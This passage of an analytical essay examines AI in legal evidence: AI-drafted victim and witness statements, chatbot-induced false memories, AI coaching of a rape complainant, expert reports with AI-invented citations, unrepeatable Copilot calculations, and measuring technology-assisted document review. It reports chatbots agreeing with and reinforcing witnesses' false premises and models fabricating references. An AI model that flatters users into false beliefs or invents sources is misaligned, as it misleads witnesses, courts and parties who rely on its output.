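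Models also tend to broaden claims when they summarise. A finding about the patients in one trial might become a claim about patients in general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. In a comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse.

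Neither study used testimony, and an essay or a scientific abstract gives a model more room to generalise than a short account of a roofing job. Researchers could test this more directly by asking people to describe a filmed event, having a model tidy the descriptions, and checking whether the people noticed when it had removed an expression of doubt. The existing results are still enough to reject the assumption that a model asked only to improve a witness's English will leave the meaning unchanged.

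### *R v Gibson* and the most impactful statement possible

An English criminal appeal decided on 22 September 2026 shows how much AI can change a statement without inventing any facts. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article and two offences of damaging property, and had been sentenced to 44 months. At the sentencing hearing, the prosecution relied on a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime affected the victim. A police officer had produced the statement with Microsoft Copilot.

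According to Dolan and Hill, two barristers, the officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked the software for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", with a focus on the knife offence. The officer wanted the statement to meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline, and quoted from the guideline. The officer also told the software to aim for the longest possible sentence and to make the statement so "tear-jerking" that a judge would cry.

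The resulting statement drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read very much like rhetoric or advocacy. The sentencing judge had apparently noticed this too and relied on only a few facts from it, including that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The appeal court was satisfied that these facts came from the interview and that the statement had not increased the sentence, so this ground of appeal failed. The court still called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and held that no police officer "should ever prepare a witness statement of any kind in ...", and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. The officer was removed from frontline duties and faced an investigation into this and other cases.

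A requirement that every fact come from the interview might not have stopped this officer, because the facts that mattered did come from it. The software chose which facts to include and supplied the emotion, and together these are a large part of the evidence in a victim personal statement. A judge who reads that someone is afraid to leave the house needs to know whether the victim put it that way or a model chose the words to match a guideline. A rule requiring the victim's own words protects that information.

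Dolan and Hill argue that the court was criticising the corruption of the evidence and that AI was only the means. That seems a correct reading of the judgment, since an officer skilled at writing melodrama could have produced the same statement by hand. But the software let an officer without that skill produce it in a few minutes, and most statements don't come with a record of such candid instructions. If the officer had asked for a "clear and compelling" statement instead, the result might have been nearly as slanted and much harder to criticise.

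### How questions change what people remember

In Gibson's case, the software changed the victim's words, but there is no suggestion that it changed her memory. A witness who discusses an event with a chatbot runs a different risk, because the conversation may affect what they later say even if the chatbot writes none of their statement.

In their classic study *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb in the question. The average estimate was 40.5 miles per hour when the verb was "smashed" and 31.8 when it was "contacted".

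The verb might have changed only the students' guesses and not their memory, so Loftus and Palmer ran another experiment. They showed 150 students a film of a crash. Fifty were then asked a question with "smashed", fifty were asked one with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said they had seen it, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those who had not been asked about speed. Most of the "smashed" group still answered correctly, but changing "hit" to "smashed" more than doubled the number of people who reported something that wasn't there. This is why Practice Direction 57AC covers the interview as well as the draft.

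Chatbots can distort a witness's memory more than written questions can. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan, Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery and divided them into four groups. One group had no interview. The other three answered questions, some misleading, from a survey form, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot that used a language model. One question implied that the robbers had come by car, although they had come on foot.

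In the language-model group, 36.4% of responses to the misleading questions showed false memories, more than three times the rate in the group without an interview and 1.7 times the rate in the survey group. A week later, the number of false memories had not fallen, and the language-model group remained more confident in them than the group without an interview.

The design favoured this result because the researchers wrote the misleading questions themselves and instructed the chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. The experiment therefore shows the effect a chatbot can have when it is given a false premise, but it does not measure how often an ordinary chatbot would introduce one. Still, a witness can easily supply the false premise. If the homeowner asks for help remembering the ten-year guarantee, a chatbot that tends to agree may assume there was one.

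A later experiment suggests that conversation itself contributes to false memories. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025), 180 people read an article, then some read a summary of it and others discussed it with a chatbot. In some conditions, the summary or chatbot included subtle falsehoods. The misleading summary increased false memories, but the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. Again, the researchers had planted the falsehoods, so the experiment does not show what happens when witnesses prepare with an ordinary chatbot that has no instruction to mislead them.

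### *R v FGD* and the complainant who prepared with AI

That is roughly what happened in a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, although nobody can say whether it affected the complainant's memory. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026), the complainant was the only prosecution witness. The defence said there had been no penetration or, if there had been, the complainant had consented. During cross-examination, the defence barrister challenged the complainant about where they had been at a particular time that night. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and returned the next day with screenshots. The defence asked to see the whole phone, and the recorder (a part-time judge) ordered a full download.

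Two documents on the phone summarised what the complainant remembered of the night, then listed 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers, under headings such as consent and physical evidence. The complainant said they had "put stuff into AI" to prepare for court. The text was warm and personal, with advice to have someone with them and a promise to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The defence did not accept that AI had written the text and suggested that a real person might have, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that it was AI.

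English law allows witness familiarisation, such as explaining how a courtroom works, but prohibits coaching witnesses on their evidence. In the leading case, *R v Momodou* (2005), the court warned that even an honest witness may change the emphasis of their evidence to fit what seems a more accurate or better remembered account. The recorder decided that the documents amounted to coaching. The defence argued that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's evidence from the coach's, and the prosecution barrister appeared to concede that the case could not go on. The recorder therefore halted the case as an abuse of process.

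On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial. It agreed that coaching is forbidden "by any means", but held that the recorder had not properly considered whether the trial itself could deal with the problem. The complainant's main evidence was a police interview recorded soon after the complaint, apparently some years before they used the AI, and there were also text messages to friends from the time. As far as the court could tell, the AI could have affected only the answers in cross-examination, and the jury could compare those with the suggested answers.

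The court also noted that coaching normally happens in private, so nobody can discover exactly what the coach said. In this case, everything the AI "coach" had provided was on record and could be shown to the jury.

This is a good argument, but the Court of Appeal noted that nobody knew what prompts the complainant had used. If a suggested answer said that the complainant could barely stand, the jury would need to know whether the complainant had told the AI so or the AI had added it as a persuasive detail. The suggested answers alone could not settle this. A full log would, but it still couldn't show how much using the AI had changed the complainant's memory. The early recording is better protection because it preserves the account from before the AI could affect it.

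Despite that outcome, the court said all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence, and that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding the evidence. It also warned complainants in sexual cases that using AI may lead to a more intrusive search of their online activity. The same principles probably apply in civil cases, according to *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026), a note by the law firm Bristows. In a civil case in March 2026, *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, the High Court rejected all of a claimant's evidence after it emerged that someone was coaching him through smart glasses during cross-examination.

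### What counts as "influenced"

The two appeals help to explain why the Civil Justice Council's working group changed its test. The interim test listed altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting and rephrasing. In the neighbour's sentence, changing Tuesday to Thursday alters the evidence, adding the clear view from the garden embellishes it, and removing "I think" strengthens it. A model would dilute it by adding "to the best of my limited recollection". Rephrasing need not change the meaning, so by including it the group made the interim test cover wording as well as meaning.

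The interim list would have covered the statement in *Gibson* if it had been a trial statement in a civil case. The list was less suited to the conduct in *FGD*. If the complainant had been a civil witness who rehearsed with a chatbot and then dictated a statement to a solicitor, the solicitor could have truthfully declared that AI had generated none of the statement.

Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reported that respondents feared AI tools could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that might not be obvious. According to Legal Futures, the stated aim of the final report's "generated or influenced" test is to secure the integrity of the evidence and ensure it is in the witness's own words.

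The new test is wider because it covers a chatbot that changed what the witness says without drafting anything. But it may also be narrower, because a witness could argue that AI didn't influence the *substantive* content if it rephrased a sentence without changing its meaning. That argument conflicts with the group's stated aim, since a rephrased sentence is no longer in the witness's own words. The practice direction will have to settle this, ideally with examples.

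Law360 reported lawyers' complaint that the word could catch routine preparation and research, and that complaint is also fair. Suppose the homeowner's solicitor uses AI to find an old email, and reading it reminds the homeowner that the builder visited in March. The AI has influenced the statement in the sense that the statement would otherwise not mention March. But the same would have happened if a paralegal had found the email, and Practice Direction 57AC already deals with documents that refresh a witness's memory. It would be sensible to exclude AI that only finds an existing document, and to include AI that suggests facts, interpretations or answers.

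A more basic difficulty is that witnesses may not know whether AI influenced them. The people in Loftus and Palmer's experiment who reported broken glass presumably did not know that a verb had affected their answer. A witness whose memory changed in the same way could sincerely but wrongly declare that AI had no influence. The working group wanted to focus on the result of using AI rather than the use itself, but witnesses can report the use much more reliably. They know whether they asked a chatbot about the event, showed it their account or let it redraft a paragraph. A declaration about those actions would be easier to make honestly and to check.

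The proposed form also makes it hard for a witness of fact to disclose AI use, because it provides only for a denial, whereas an expert who used AI can explain how. Dolan and Hill suggest that the statement of truth could confirm either that the statement is the person's own and not produced by AI, or that they used AI to assist. The House of Lords now requests the same confirmation from people who send written evidence to its committees. A court would need some detail with the second option, because "I used AI" covers both a spelling correction and 24 suggested answers.

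### Lawyers who redraft and witnesses who need help

One objection is that lawyers already redraft witness statements, so it is unclear why a chatbot's version of "black sheet stuff" should be worse than a solicitor's. Dolan and Hill confirm that no rule requires witnesses to write their own statements. Police officers often take an account over the phone and read it back, and lawyers may review a draft for completeness and suggest further matters to cover. Many statements therefore contain sentences that the witness would never have said unprompted.

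AI redrafting of a witness's words is often no different from a lawyer's. The Civil Justice Council came close to admitting this when it observed that a lawyer might use AI to improve the grammar or find a better way of expressing what the witness said, just as the lawyer might do by hand. It added that this would appear to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC permits. That is hard to reconcile with its own decision to treat grammar correction as an administrative use, and it suggests that the problem is redrafting, whether a lawyer or AI does it.

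A solicitor, however, can ask the neighbour what the black stuff looked like before calling it a membrane, and can explain to the court how the word got into the statement. The solicitor also has a professional duty not to mislead the court and, under Practice Direction 57AC, must certify how the statement was prepared. A chatbot can ask questions too, but it can't be disciplined for misleading the court. If a solicitor uses AI and then checks the result against a recording of the interview, most of these protections remain. The case for a special rule is stronger when a witness uses a chatbot alone at home, with no lawyer asking the questions and nobody keeping notes.

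It would be fairest to apply the same standard to rewording a witness's account with or without AI. Whoever rewords it should keep the original, and the witness should check that the new version preserves their doubts as well as their facts. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an article for Queensland solicitors, recommends keeping the first draft for this reason and warns that using a chatbot to tidy a statement's wording may produce a document that is no longer the witness's account. The Civil Justice Council had a similar concern about statements prepared with AI if nobody has to keep the notes or audio of the interview.

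A harder objection to answer is that some witnesses can't produce a usable statement without help, for example because they speak little English or have a disability that affects speech or writing. A strict rule could keep their evidence out of court or leave them worse off than a fluent opponent.

The existing rules for translation already offer a reasonable model. The witness makes a statement in their own language, a translator certifies the English version, and the court can have both. The Civil Justice Council did not want to discourage people without lawyers from using AI translation. It asked whether courts should accept publicly available tools if the party identifies the tool and the other side can check the result by using it. Running the same tool again is a weak check because it may repeat the mistake. A check by a speaker of the language, or at least with a different tool, would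 be better. But the principle is sound because the original wording survives and anyone can consult it.

Disability raises a more difficult problem. The interim report listed accessibility software among the administrative uses, on the understanding that it generates no substantive content. That is true of a screen reader, but not of a tool that helps someone with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, by turning "roof, men, Tuesday, no black" into a complete sentence. "No black" could mean that there was no membrane or that the witness didn't see one. The tool's sentence has to express one meaning or the other, and this may be the point in dispute. Transcripts of these witnesses' speech may also contain more errors. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia, apparently in part because of their longer pauses.

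English criminal courts already provide intermediaries, people who help vulnerable witnesses understand questions and communicate their answers. Courts could treat an AI tool similarly. The witness's original words or key presses would stay on the record, the tool would offer more than one possible sentence, and someone would confirm the chosen meaning with simple questions that don't suggest an answer. The own-words rule applies only "if practicable", so it can allow for such a tool. The declaration should allow for it too, since a witness with aphasia who needs one could not honestly declare that AI had no influence on the statement.

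## Expert opinion and reasoning that can be questioned

The neighbour can tell the court about "black sheet stuff", but not whether a roof without it would leak. The homeowner's surveyor can give an opinion on that, despite never having seen the roofers at work.

The surveyor will rely on a moisture meter, weather records and research that other people produced. If courts allowed experts to use only first-hand knowledge, each expert would have to repeat much of the work in their discipline before every trial. In *R v Abadom* (1983), an expert matched glass from a robbery suspect's shoes to a broken window, and used Home Office statistics to show that only 4% of glass samples had the same refractive index. The defence objected that the expert had not collected the statistics. The English Court of Appeal held that experts may draw on other people's work in forming an opinion, but should say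 which work they used so that others can judge the conclusion.

In England, an expert's report must identify the literature it relies on and say who carried out any test. The expert signs a statement that the opinions are their "true and complete professional opinions". According to The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), English experts must also consider facts that count against their opinion and say when a question falls outside their expertise. The Federal Court of Australia likewise expects a report to contain the expert's own opinion and reasoning. An assistant can take damp readings for a surveyor, but the surveyor has to be able to explain in the witness box why the readings point to a missing membrane and not a blocked gutter.

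### What experts use AI for

The best-known figures come from the *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025) by Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses. In the survey, 20% of experts had used AI in the role, up from 9.31% a year earlier. They mostly used it for research, though some used it for rephrasing, proofreading or calculation. One respondent with dyslexia used it to write more detailed reports. Another used ChatGPT as a "debating board" to challenge their own opinions, but not to write anything. About 89% wanted specific guidance.

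The 20% is a rough figure. Some respondents counted AI-assisted Google searches and grammar checkers as AI, and others who use the same tools may have answered no. The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Hilborne (2026), in *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK*, reported that about 7,500 of the 31,000 experts do the work regularly, and 71% of Bond Solon's respondents worked in healthcare. In a 2026 report by the consultancy Secretariat, 17% of firms were using AI with expert witnesses and another 45% were evaluating it, but these figures cover firms, so they don't show whether experts' own use has grown.

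### Why a declaration might be enough

Those who would let experts use AI if they declare it argue that an expert's opinion is useful to a judge because of the material, method and reasoning behind it. The other side can test all three if the expert reveals them and can answer questions about them. On this view, AI use doesn't prevent such testing as long as the expert describes it in enough detail. A declaration therefore protects what the court needs, while a ban would also rule out useful work.

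The first premise is mostly right, although judges also give weight to an expert's experience and independence. The second holds only if the other side can afford the testing, which usually means hiring its own expert. The third is the most doubtful, and whether it holds depends on what the AI did.

### Searching the literature: *Kohls v Ellison*

In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to spread deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) to influence an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued to block the law. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended it with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock explained, under penalty of perjury, how deepfakes affect people and politics.

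Two of the articles that Hancock cited did not exist, and a third citation named the wrong authors. Hancock admitted using OpenAI's GPT-4o while researching and drafting. According to Hancock, the draft contained the note "[cite]" as a reminder to add references later, and the model generated references in response. Hancock stood by the substance of the declaration, and Ellison's office asked to file a corrected version.

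In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration, writing that the fake citations shattered Hancock's credibility with the court. She found the explanation plausible and did not object to the use of AI for research, but suggested that lawyers may need to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI and how they checked the results. The law firm Kennedys, in *AI*, quotes her remark that an expert on AI misinformation had "fallen victim to the siren call of relying too heavily on AI". The state did not need the declaration, because she refused on other grounds to suspend the law.

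A declaration of AI use would have added little here, since anyone who looked for the articles could discover that they were missing. Hancock needed to read them. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council doubted that experts should necessarily have to disclose using AI for research, though its proposed declaration would have covered such use.

A better reason to declare an AI search is that it can miss things. If the surveyor's tool finds five real studies linking missing membranes to leaks but overlooks two that found no link, every citation will be accurate and the report will still mislead. One of Bond Solon's respondents checked ChatGPT's references and found no outright mistakes, but several places where it had missed subtle differences. Stating the search terms and databases would let an opposing expert repeat the search. The Academy of Experts generally treats research as a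 low-risk use, but warns that it may be high-risk if the expert is unfamiliar with the topic. That seems right, because such an expert would not notice what was missing.

Experts continue to make Hancock's mistake, sometimes with worse consequences. In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington ended an army nurse's lawsuit over allegedly contaminated supplements, according to Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*. The judge concluded that a key expert had destroyed their credibility with false citations generated by AI.

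### Running a calculation: *Matter of Weber*

In October 2024, the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, decided *Matter of Weber*, a dispute about a family trust. The objector claimed that the trustee should have sold a property in the Bahamas sooner and invested the money. The objector's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust had lost and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check the calculations.

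Ranson could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, say what sources it had used or explain how it worked. Judge Jonathan Schopf then tried it on court computers, asking what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. Three attempts produced $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. Schopf thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. He rejected Ranson's damages estimate, which also had other weaknesses, and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it. Such evidence should then go through a *Frye* hearing, in which a New York court considers whether the relevant experts generally accept a method.

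The judge's experiment was weaker evidence against Copilot than it looked. Copilot's three answers differed by about 0.3%, and different assumptions about dates or dividends could explain that gap. Even identical answers could have been wrong. All three imply growth of about 8.65% a year, so if the fund actually grew more slowly, all three were wrong. The judge also asked Copilot whether it was reliable, but its own answer is poor evidence of its reliability.

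The more serious problem was that Ranson could not reconstruct the check. The calculation itself is simple. If *r*₁ is the fund's return in the first year, including dividends, and *r*ₙ its return in the last period, then

final value = $250,000 × (1 + *r*₁) × (1 + *r*₂) × … × (1 + *r*ₙ).

An expert who asks AI to build a spreadsheet for this calculation can check the returns against the fund's published figures and give the file to the other side. Anyone can then rerun the calculation without AI, so it hardly matters who wrote the formula. A declaration works well for a calculation like this, provided the expert hands over the working with it.

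### Drafting a conclusion for the expert to adopt

Suppose the surveyor uploads photographs, meter readings and the building contract, and a model writes, "The lack of a membrane caused the leak." The surveyor reads this, agrees and signs.

An expert is in a better position to adopt a draft than a witness of fact, because the surveyor can check a sentence against the readings and what is known about roofs, while the neighbour has only memory. If the surveyor checks it properly, the sentence may be as well supported as one they wrote unaided. But people find it easier to agree with a plausible answer than to notice which other answers it left out, so the surveyor might never think about the gutter.

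In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an English family case that So describes, an independent social worker used Copilot to produce a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives who might care for the children. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give that evidence considerable weight. Such assessments depend heavily on the assessor's own judgement of people they have met, which the other side cannot check by rerunning a calculation.

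In one American case, an expert chose the conclusion before AI drafted the reasons. Koebler (2026), in *'Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault'*, reported on litigation over a 2020 explosion in Houston that killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. The manufacturer 3M had hired an expert who used ChatGPT to write significant portions of a report. The prompts, which came out in the case, asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" that defended 3M's standard of care and showed that 3M was "0% at fault". An expert could write a partisan report without AI, but experts should have to keep their prompts because these can give the other side evidence of partisanship that it would rarely get from an expert's private thoughts.

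After a solicitor asked one of Bond Solon's clients to work from an AI-generated draft report, the company asked its respondents whether they would accept such an instruction, and only 14% said they would. Mr Justice Waksman, who heads the court that deals with construction and technology disputes, called the solicitor's insistence a "gross breach of duty", according to Solicitor News' *High Court warns experts after solicitor insisted on using AI drafted report*. The objection holds even if the draft is excellent, because one side's lawyer has supplied the opinion that the court wanted from someone independent.

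Declaring that AI drafted the conclusion, unlike declaring a search or a calculation, therefore gives the court reason to ask whether the expert has an opinion of their own. A truthful answer may leave the report with little weight. An expert could reduce this risk by writing down a provisional opinion before asking AI to challenge it, much as the respondent with the "debating board" did. The barrister James McCreath, quoted by the surveyors' professional body RICS, was content for experts to use AI for a first draft of complex factual material, but said they must still check the detail because "the court cares about what you think".

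### Permission in New South Wales and declarations elsewhere

The other courts share New South Wales's concern with the expert's own reasoning, so that concern can't explain why only New South Wales requires permission. Requiring permission lets the court intervene before the expert uses AI. A judge who reads a declaration afterwards can discount a bad report, but can't retrieve confidential medical records that the expert has already uploaded to a public chatbot. Confidentiality seems to matter to the Supreme Court, since according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Integrating AI Into NSW Expert Reports*, the application must also state the program's confidentiality settings. An early decision can also save the client from paying for a report that the court later rejects.

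Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy with its own interest in expert work, calls these requirements some of the most cautious in the world. It compared them with guidance from six other places, including Singapore, Hong Kong and New Zealand, and found that none required permission. It proposed that experts instead certify that they kept the material confidential, checked the AI's output and formed their opinions independently. It also warned that discussing proposed AI use could reveal a party's strategy to its opponent. Another drawback is that experts often don't know which analyses they will need until they start work.

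The Federal Court of Australia says it prefers disclosure because disclosure prevents the court and other parties from being misled about how evidence was produced, and gives the court information for future reviews of its rules. Carolino reported that the English working group also emphasised transparency, although it had at first thought that a rule on applying for permission might help.

Cost favours declarations over court permission in most cases. *'An endangered species'* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Justice Michael Lee, a Federal Court judge, argued that expensive expert evidence helps to put litigation beyond the reach of ordinary people, and questioned whether the traditional expert witness would survive the next decade. Requiring experts to apply to the court before using AI to summarise a long document would add to that expense. The case for requiring permission is much stronger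 when an expert wants to upload sensitive records, or to use an untested tool for the analysis on which the whole opinion will depend.

At Bond Solon's conference in November 2026, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the English working group, urged experts to start disclosing AI use immediately rather than wait for new rules. She warned that those who did not could face searching questions in cross-examination about anything that may "directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence. She also advised experts to check, on receiving instructions, whether data protection, intellectual property or regulatory rules prevent them from using AI, and then to discuss any planned use with the solicitor. She saw the main risk as "the erosion of independent judgment", with experts outsourcing their opinions to an AI agent.

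Smith expected the declaration to cover the expert's method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. The interim report had proposed naming it every time, though it warned that this might seem to shift responsibility from a lawyer to the tool. The name is useless for a grammar check, but the other side can't repeat a calculation or an analysis of photographs without knowing the tool and its version, so these cases ought to count as exceptional.

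The Academy of Experts offers a workable way to decide how much of an expert's AI use to record. It prohibits experts from outsourcing their work completely. It classes AI use as high-risk when the AI generates the opinion or performs material analysis underlying it, and tells experts to clear such use with the instructing lawyers and keep the prompts. Experts may not need to tell the lawyers about low-risk uses, such as checking grammar, but should still be ready to explain them under cross-examination.

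### Rule 702 and proposed Rule 707

American federal judges assess an expert's method before a jury hears the opinion. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
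- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An expert in Ranson's position would struggle with the last two. The spreadsheet would probably pass, whether or not AI built it.

Rule 702 applies to a witness who gives an opinion, so it may not cover a machine's output offered without an expert. Suppose the builder's lawyer files an AI program's estimate of the roof's age. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence proposed Rule 707 for this situation and opened it for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The machine's output would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would have applied to the same evidence from a human witness. Rule 707 would exempt "simple scientific instruments", such as a thermometer or an electronic scale.

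The rule has not taken effect and could not do so before December 2027, because a federal evidence rule needs the approval of several judicial bodies, including the Supreme Court, and Congress can then block it.

Critics object to the rule for different reasons. Some consider it unnecessary, because judges can already require proof that a machine produces accurate results. The Justice Department's representative voted against publishing the proposal. Others fear that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts, because it sets out how to get machine output admitted. A third group worries that the word "simple" is too vague, and that lawyers will have to prove the reliability of software everyone already trusts.

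The most serious of these fears is that parties might do without experts. A party could satisfy the judge with validation studies, leaving the other side nobody to cross-examine on whether the program suited this particular roof. But without the rule, a party might get the output admitted on weaker proof, and there would still be nobody to question. The rule also doesn't address the danger Roth warned about, that an expert might merely repeat what a machine produced. Judges would have to catch that under Rule 702 by asking what the expert added.

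### Results whose derivation nobody can inspect

A surveyor can explain a spreadsheet line by line. But suppose an AI system examines photographs of the stained ceiling and estimates that water has been coming in for 14 months. The estimate depends on millions or billions of numerical settings that nobody can read as a chain of reasons. The system may generate an explanation if asked, but the explanation might not describe how it reached the figure. Can the surveyor answer for such an estimate?

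One reply is that experts have always relied on things they can't fully explain. Few surveyors could describe the electronics of a moisture meter. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and they could already have testified that it relieved pain. In both cases, people had checked the results against known answers or outcomes often enough to justify relying on the meter or the drug. An expert can defend that record and explain why it applies to the current case without knowing how the particular result was produced.

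This reply is sound, but it covers much less AI use than it may seem to, because the record has to be for the same task under similar conditions. A program that developers have tested on thousands of water stains of known age might qualify. A general-purpose chatbot would not qualify merely because it is good at other things, and its provider may have changed the model since the last test. Its answer, unlike a moisture meter's reading, may also depend on how the surveyor worded the question.

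Even if a program has a good record, a court may let the other side examine how it works. In *State v Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its developer cited published validation studies and wanted to keep the source code secret. The appeal court held that the defence was entitled to inspect the code to challenge the program's reliability, under conditions that protected trade secrets.

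Inspecting the ceiling program's code and settings would help less, because they would not show why it estimated 14 months. The builder's expert would learn more by running it on ceilings whose history is known, and on the same ceiling photographed in different light. The surveyor should already have run these tests, or found someone who had. Otherwise, the surveyor can tell the judge the program's estimate but can't give a good reason to believe it.

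## Document review and accuracy that can be measured

Lawyers who use software to search a client's files can test it on the files in the case itself. They can take a random sample of the documents it rejected, read them and count the ones it should have kept. A surveyor who uses a program to date water stains is in a weaker position, because he has to rely on tests done on other ceilings.

The homeowner's emails with the builder might take an afternoon to read. But if the builder is a national company, it may hold 100,000 emails, invoices and messages from the period. Its lawyers have to search these for documents about the roof and hand them over, even those that help the homeowner.

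### How software ranks or labels documents

In technology-assisted review (TAR), software learns from lawyers' decisions about some documents and predicts which of the others are relevant. The Judiciary of England and Wales classes TAR as AI in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025).

The lawyers first narrow the collection by date and file owner, and remove duplicates. One of them then reads a sample and marks each document as relevant or not. The software identifies what the relevant ones have in common and scores every remaining document. The lawyers keep the documents above a chosen score and read a random sample of those below it to estimate how many relevant documents they missed.

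In a newer version, continuous active learning, the software shows human reviewers the unread documents it rates most likely to be relevant. It learns from each decision throughout the review and rescores the remaining documents. The reviewers stop when relevant documents become rare.

A lawyer using a language model writes a prompt that describes what counts as relevant, and nobody has to label examples first. The model then labels each document, often with reasons and quotations. The lawyer normally tests the prompt on a sample and revises it. The model can still miss whatever the prompt doesn't describe, whereas ranking software tends to repeat the mistakes of the people who trained it.

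### Recall, precision and elusion

Lawyers use three measures to check the result:

- Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the search found.
- Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant.
- Elusion is the share of the rejected documents that are relevant.

Suppose the builder's software selects 12,000 of the 100,000 documents. People read all 12,000 and find that 9,000 are relevant. They also read 2,000 documents drawn at random from the 88,000 that the software rejected, and 20 of these turn out to be relevant. Then

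precision = 9,000 ÷ 12,000 = 75%

elusion ≈ 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%

missed documents ≈ 1% × 88,000 = 880

recall ≈ 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 880) ≈ 91%.

The sample might by chance contain a higher or lower proportion of relevant documents than the full set of rejected documents. With 20 found in 2,000, the 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%. (If the lawyers drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.) This range corresponds to roughly 540 to 1,350 missed documents and recall of 87% to 94%. The lawyers would have to read about four times as many rejected documents to halve the width of the interval.

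An elusion rate of 1% can accompany high or low recall, depending on how many relevant documents there are. If the software had found only 1,120 relevant documents and missed the same 880, elusion would still be 1% and recall would be 56%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn about this problem in collections where few documents are relevant. They also argue that a reasonable recall target depends on what is at stake, and reject the common belief that a review is complete once recall reaches a fixed figure such as 75% or 80%.

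The calculation also assumes that the people who read the 12,000 documents made no mistakes. If they wrongly threw out 1,000 relevant ones, the builder would hand over 9,000 of about 10,880, and recall would be 83%. A sample of the 88,000 could not reveal this, because the missing documents were among the 12,000. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, whose author advises claimants' lawyers, describes a hypothetical review in which estimated recall falls from 76% to 37% once the lawyers also sample the documents that people have read. American judges in two large cases, about sexual assaults on Uber passengers and the price of insulin, refused to accept a sample drawn only from the rejected documents.

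### From keyword searches to *Pyrrho*

Lawyers can badly misjudge how much their searches find. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron tested experienced lawyers who used keywords to search a collection they knew well. Ahmadia and colleagues recount that the lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents but were finding only about 20%. Keyword searches fail partly because people use different words for the same thing, so a search for "membrane" would miss an email about "black sheet stuff".

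In 2011 the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack argued that technology-assisted review could be both more accurate and cheaper than having people read everything. They used results from a 2009 research exercise on 569,034 emails, of which typically fewer than 1% were relevant to a given topic. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the most precise search had 88.4% precision and 69.2% recall, and the least precise had 67.3% precision and 86.5% recall.

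Courts soon accepted the method. A New York judge approved it in *Da Silva Moore v Publicis Groupe* in 2012, relying on the party's proposed quality checks. HSF Kramer's *Use of predictive coding for e-disclosure endorsed by English High Court* (2016) notes that by 2015 another New York decision had called a party's right to use the method "black letter law".

In 2016, an English court approved the use of what was then called predictive coding in a claim for tens of millions of pounds against former company directors. Software had removed duplicates from more than 17.6 million files on back-up tapes, leaving about 3.1 million. Both sides agreed to use predictive coding, and one party's solicitor suggested training it on 1,600 to 1,800 documents. Approving the plan in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, Matthews (2016) wrote that what matters fundamentally in disclosure is "the scope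 and quality of the search". The rules already allowed automated searches where reading every document would be unreasonable, with the caveat that these would often be insufficient alone.

This test measures how well the search works and does not specify whether people or software should do the reading. A witness statement, by contrast, should be in the witness's own words, and it can break that rule even if every fact in it is right.

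### Language models against human reviewers

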